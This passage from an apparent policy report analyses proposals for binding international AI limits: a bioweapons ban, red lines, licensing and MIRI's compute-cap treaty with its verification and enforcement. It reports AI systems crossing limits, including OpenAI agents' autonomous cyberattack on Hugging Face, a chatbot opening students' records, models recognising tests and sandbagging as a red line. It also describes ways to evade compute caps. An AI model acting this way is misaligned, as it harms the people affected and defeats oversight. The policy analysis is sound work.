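The way the UN chooses its Secretary-General may encourage caution. The General Assembly makes the appointment on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, China and the other permanent members can each veto a candidate. Candidates therefore have a reason not to campaign for oversight of American or Chinese laboratories. A Secretary-General already in office has more freedom, particularly in a final term.

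Supporters could protect the proposal by putting it in a General Assembly resolution. This would give UN staff a mandate to continue and let governments decide what "independent oversight" means, though it would not bind states. Finland, Norway and Barbados could present a draft before the Dialogue in May, and they would have another chance to gather support at the AI summit in Switzerland in June. The G20 summit in Manchester would be too late, since Gill expects it in December 2027, a few weeks after Guterres's one-year deadline.

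## Proposals for binding limits and how they could be checked

Unlike the Bridgetown framework, four proposals would put binding limits on developers or users. They are, from narrowest to broadest, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, a set of international red lines, licences for frontier developers, and a treaty that caps the size of training runs. The treaty is in one respect the easiest to check, because a large training run needs a building full of expensive chips, whereas someone designing a virus may need only a laptop and access to a model.

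### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

States have already outlawed most of what Dario Amodei asked the Security Council to ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop or produce biological weapons by any method, and a 2004 Security Council resolution obliges every state to keep them from private groups. A new agreement would add most if it put duties on AI developers. Amodei seems to have had such duties in mind, since he also asked for better ways to verify what models can do.

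A developer would then have to test whether its model can help someone make a weapon, and block that help. British government testers needed more than seven hours to get past one model's biological safeguards, and states would have to agree on whether that is strong enough. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove any block. A strict ban would therefore forbid companies from releasing open models above some level of biological skill, and China, which promotes open models, would probably resist that.

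The 1975 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A ban on using AI to help make biological weapons would be even harder to enforce against users, because the violation may be just a conversation with a model. Governments could more easily check developers' safeguards. They could also require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders, which would help regardless of which AI model the customer used.

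### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous ever to allow. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and AI company employees signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on such bans, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers want an agreement to include a list of prohibited practices, independent audits and an international body to monitor compliance, according to the Ukrainian site Mezha.

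With less than a month to go, governments have no such agreement. The Paris Call covers some of the same dangers but sets no shared limits. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted in 2025 that American opposition would make concrete results unlikely, and so far it has been right. The call for red lines has gained supporters, though, and now lists more than 300 prominent people. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and Z.ai, the Chinese company whose open model Hugging Face used to defend itself.

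The call does not endorse any particular red line, which made it easier to sign. The organisers only give examples. Some concern how AI is used, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, scoring citizens or passing a chatbot off as a person, and others concern how AI systems behave. Transformer reports that an earlier statement, which many of the same people signed, was more specific. It would ban AI systems from copying themselves without permission, seeking power, carrying out cyberattacks on their own and deliberately doing badly in tests.

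A ban on an AI behaviour is harder to enforce than a ban on a use. A ban on a use resembles ordinary law, since a person decides to break it, but an AI system can break a ban on a behaviour without anybody telling it to. In July, OpenAI's agents did what the proposed ban on autonomous cyberattacks would prohibit. If that ban had been in force, OpenAI would have broken it without intending to, and a penalty afterwards would not have protected Hugging Face.

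The earlier statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden on developers to show in advance that their systems will not cross a line, and suggests they do this through rigorous testing, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof. These methods differ enormously in difficulty. Developers can test a model today, though it may recognise the test, but nobody can prove mathematically how a frontier model will behave. The most important question for a treaty to settle is therefore which standard of proof developers must meet.

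### Licences for frontier developers

Yoshua Bengio proposes a licensing authority that would judge, before training and again before deployment, whether a developer has shown that its system is safe. Its licences would cover models that a company does not release, which European law mostly does not regulate during testing.

An official deciding on the first licence cannot test the model, because it does not exist yet. She could examine how the company plans to contain it, whether monitoring software will run throughout training, who can shut the training down, and what went wrong with the previous model. Companies can answer these questions, and asking some of them would have exposed OpenAI's weaknesses before July. But good answers show only that the company is taking precautions. If the authority requires only precautions, it can grant licences and development will continue more carefully.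 Requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban, because nobody can yet supply that proof.

Licensing also needs international agreement. Shipowners have long registered their vessels in countries with lax rules, and AI developers could train their models in such countries too. A common standard would prevent this only if countries could check one another's licensing authorities, since a government that wants its companies to win might approve every application.

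*An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026), written by an AI auditor, proposes weaker rules. Companies would have to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and accept audits that reach their testing environments. Nobody would need permission to train a model. August describes a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records. Its engineers fixed the fault and kept no official record, because no rule required one. These audits would create more work for auditors like August, but the example supports the point that outsiders often learn about failures only through a company's goodwill.

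August prefers these measures to a pause because "No company or country can afford to stop first". This is a good objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to a treaty under which everyone stops together. Such a treaty depends on whether each side can tell that the others have stopped.

### A treaty that caps training

Proposals for a worldwide cap on training date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a draft moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out the idea in much more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers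 know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

Their draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use:

- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** Developers can train freely.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** Developers must submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** The treaty prohibits training. For additional training of an existing model, the prohibition starts at 10^23 FLOP.

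A technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above the upper limit. People could also keep using today's models. But the upper limit is low, at a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to keep it at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Members would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

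### Why the drafts count computing power

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on abilities would therefore apply only once the dangerous model existed. A developer can estimate the computing power in advance with a simple rule:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 36 times the MIRI cap.

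The rule also explains the limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed, 16 chips would need about 72 years to train the 400-billion-parameter model, while 10,000 chips would need six weeks. An inspector who knows where the chips are can therefore largely work out who could train models of a given size.

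### How inspectors could check a cap

Each country would first declare its chips and its large training runs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missile sites. Governments could start this immediately. In 2023, Joe Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, though Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Declarations prove little by themselves, but inspectors could compare them with what they find.

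The next step is a register of chips. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to record the location, type and serial number of every chip in clusters above the limit, then requires an update every 90 days and two weeks' notice before anyone moves a chip. New chips would be fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only two or three companies dominate production of the special memory those processors need. Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

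Inspectors at a declared site could count the chips with methods from arms control. Methods for finding out what the chips are computing are much less developed. Training a large model requires far more data to pass between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could insist on slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also measure electricity use, or repeat samples of the work a company has declared and see whether the results match. If a company falsified 1% of its work records, repeating 300 random samples would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. But sampling works only if inspectors can repeat the work exactly, and it doesn't cover chips the company never declared.

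Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually replace some of these visits. A chip might report its location, record what it has computed, or stop working without a renewed permit. This is the least mature method. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that versions able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be ready in months. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress. Until the technology is ready, their draft would require inspectors to stay at the sites or the chips to be switched off.

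Some parts of a verification system are much closer to ready than others. Governments could soon count chips at large sites if they let one another in, but they could not yet confirm remotely that a rival's chips are doing only what the rival claims. The authors themselves describe research on AI verification as nascent. Their proposal to begin with transparency measures and add limits later fits this evidence better than adopting the full treaty immediately.

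### How a fixed cap wears out

Better algorithms would erode a fixed cap, as they do the European threshold. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues take from past trends, a model as capable as the one with 400 billion parameters would need:

| Years from now | Compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
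| 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 4 | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

The computing power required falls ninefold in two years, and after about three years and three months developers could train an equally capable model without exceeding the cap. If AI systems sped up AI research so that the requirement fell tenfold a year, this would take about a year and a half. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

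MIRI's draft treaty addresses this in two ways. The head of the technical body can lower the cap immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change. But lowering it threefold every year would soon bring ordinary computers under inspection, so MIRI also proposes stopping the research itself. This makes technical sense, because a cap on computing power alone would not limit progress from research, but it is also the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, whom governments could interview and keep track of, but concedes that a few people with common hardware might pursue a new approach unnoticed.

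Developers could also split a training run among many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 chips each could in theory reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, though slow connections between them would make this take much longer. The chips would cost about $50 million. The draft prohibits linking clusters to evade the limit and bans research into training methods that would make this easier. To detect a violation, inspectors would still have to notice the chip purchases or the traffic between clusters, or hear from someone involved.

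A secret site would be simpler to run. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the cap in 12 days, and intelligence agencies might miss a site of that size. But MIRI set the cap well below the level it considers dangerous. The same 1,000 chips would need about 14 months to train the 400-billion-parameter model, which gives whistleblowers and spies more time to expose the site. The design therefore depends on this safety margin, which better algorithms would shrink every year.

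The most serious technical weakness concerns the computing power that companies use after training. A model often gives better answers when it has longer to work on a problem, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. The MIRI draft, from August 2025, leaves existing models in use on the assumption that running them could not do much to advance AI research. That assumption now looks wrong. Anthropic's figures, though flawed, suggest that a year later its model was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. The draft also warns that once models can automate much of this work, governments will need to monitor how people run them as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. A version of the treaty written now would probably have to include such monitoring, even though nobody has shown that it can be done reliably.

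### Enforcement against a great power

MIRI's draft would give most of the power to an Executive Council whose initial members would be the United States and China. A country that suspects a violation could ask for an explanation within five days and then request an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb facilities, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

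But the council acts by consensus, even when approving surprise inspections. As the draft stands, China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block one in California. This is the same veto problem as in the Security Council, though with fewer members. Each country would keep its own intelligence services and receive all the technical body's data, so a refusal would itself be informative, but it would not make the refusing country stop what it was doing.

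The threat of force is even less credible between nuclear powers. The draft says that members will not treat a proper strike on a data centre as an act of aggression, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after missiles had landed on its territory. The threat is more credible against a small country, so the treaty would be enforceable mainly against the states least able to build a frontier model.

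Great powers can keep a treaty that nobody could force on them. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each country watched the other. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. While it lasted, each side could watch the other and had something to lose if it collapsed. An AI treaty could work the same way if both governments feared the technology more than they feared falling behind. At present, Trump "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in The Indian Express.

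### Who would hold the power, and what others would lose

Under the proposed MIRI treaty, the United States and China could amend the terms between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Countries that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned at the Security Council against forming an "us-vs-them clique" in technology. His government would find it awkward to defend a treaty that only two countries could amend.

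The draft would also have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a successful race could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive only to someone who expects the race to produce such a technology soon. Anyone who thinks it will take 50 years would be accepting surveillance now for protection from a distant danger.

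Whether the treaty is worth the lost benefits depends on the same disagreement. Existing models could keep translating and writing software, and the exemptions would protect much medical research. But the treaty would prevent general-purpose models from improving, perhaps for decades, and some of those improvements would presumably save lives. The paper proposing the treaty argues that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies giving up these benefits. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. The UN Panel gives no figure. A narrower measure, such as a licence that requires monitoring and a working shutdown, is much easier to justify to someone who takes July's attack seriously but doubts that AI will kill everyone.

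### How long binding talks take

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are the closest test of how quickly states can agree on binding limits for AI. They cover weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and are held under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which has 128 members. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that in December 2021 the members sent the issue back to a group of experts after resistance from Russia, the United States and others. Switzerland warned at the time that technology could overtake the discussions.

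Five years later, on 21 November 2026, the members agreed to continue talks until 2028. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said, as quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible text, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). They now have a mandate to develop the text, but can only recommend whether it should be binding.

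The delay came despite wide support for negotiations. The Red Cross noted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that 163 states had called for them in a General Assembly committee in October. But the Geneva convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The red lines campaign gives a ban on autonomous weapons without human control as an example of a limit most states could accept. If the campaign's organisers are right that red lines are the least that rivals can agree on, the delay in Geneva suggests that rivals may agree on very little.

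The two extra years would weaken a cap on training. At the UN Panel's rates, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow between 11 and 64 times by late 2028, and the computing power needed for a given ability would fall ninefold. A cap that was sensible when negotiations began could be useless by the time they ended, unless negotiators had also agreed on how to change it.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that Geneva is an unusually difficult case, because armies want these weapons and some are using them in war. Several AI companies, by contrast, have asked for rules. But one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI is among those resisting in Geneva, and it would give up far more under a cap than under a limit on drones.

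Willing states could also negotiate elsewhere, without a consensus rule. Campaigners suggested this in 2021, with the landmine ban as their model. That treaty took about 14 months from the first invitation to the signing ceremony in 1997, and it greatly reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The same approach could produce a ban on certain uses of AI, but a cap on training would achieve little without the United States and China, where nearly all the training it would restrict takes place.

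The fastest relevant precedent is the ban on most nuclear tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and agreed on a text ten days later. The treaty entered into force that October. The talks followed the Cuban missile crisis, and only three governments had to agree. The three governments had been discussing a ban since 1958 but had repeatedly failed to agree on how many inspections to allow. They solved this by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. Each side could monitor the banned tests for itself, and both superpowers kept testing underground.

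An AI treaty modelled on the 1963 test ban would cover only training that a rival can detect from outside the building. Its cap would therefore be much higher than MIRI's. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, would take 100,000 H100s about four months, and Scher and colleagues consider a site of that size hard to hide. The United States and China could begin to monitor a cap at that level with satellites and electricity data. It would leave much frontier training legal, as the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, but the two governments could lower it as inspections improved. To keep it effective, they would have to lower it faster than better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given capability.
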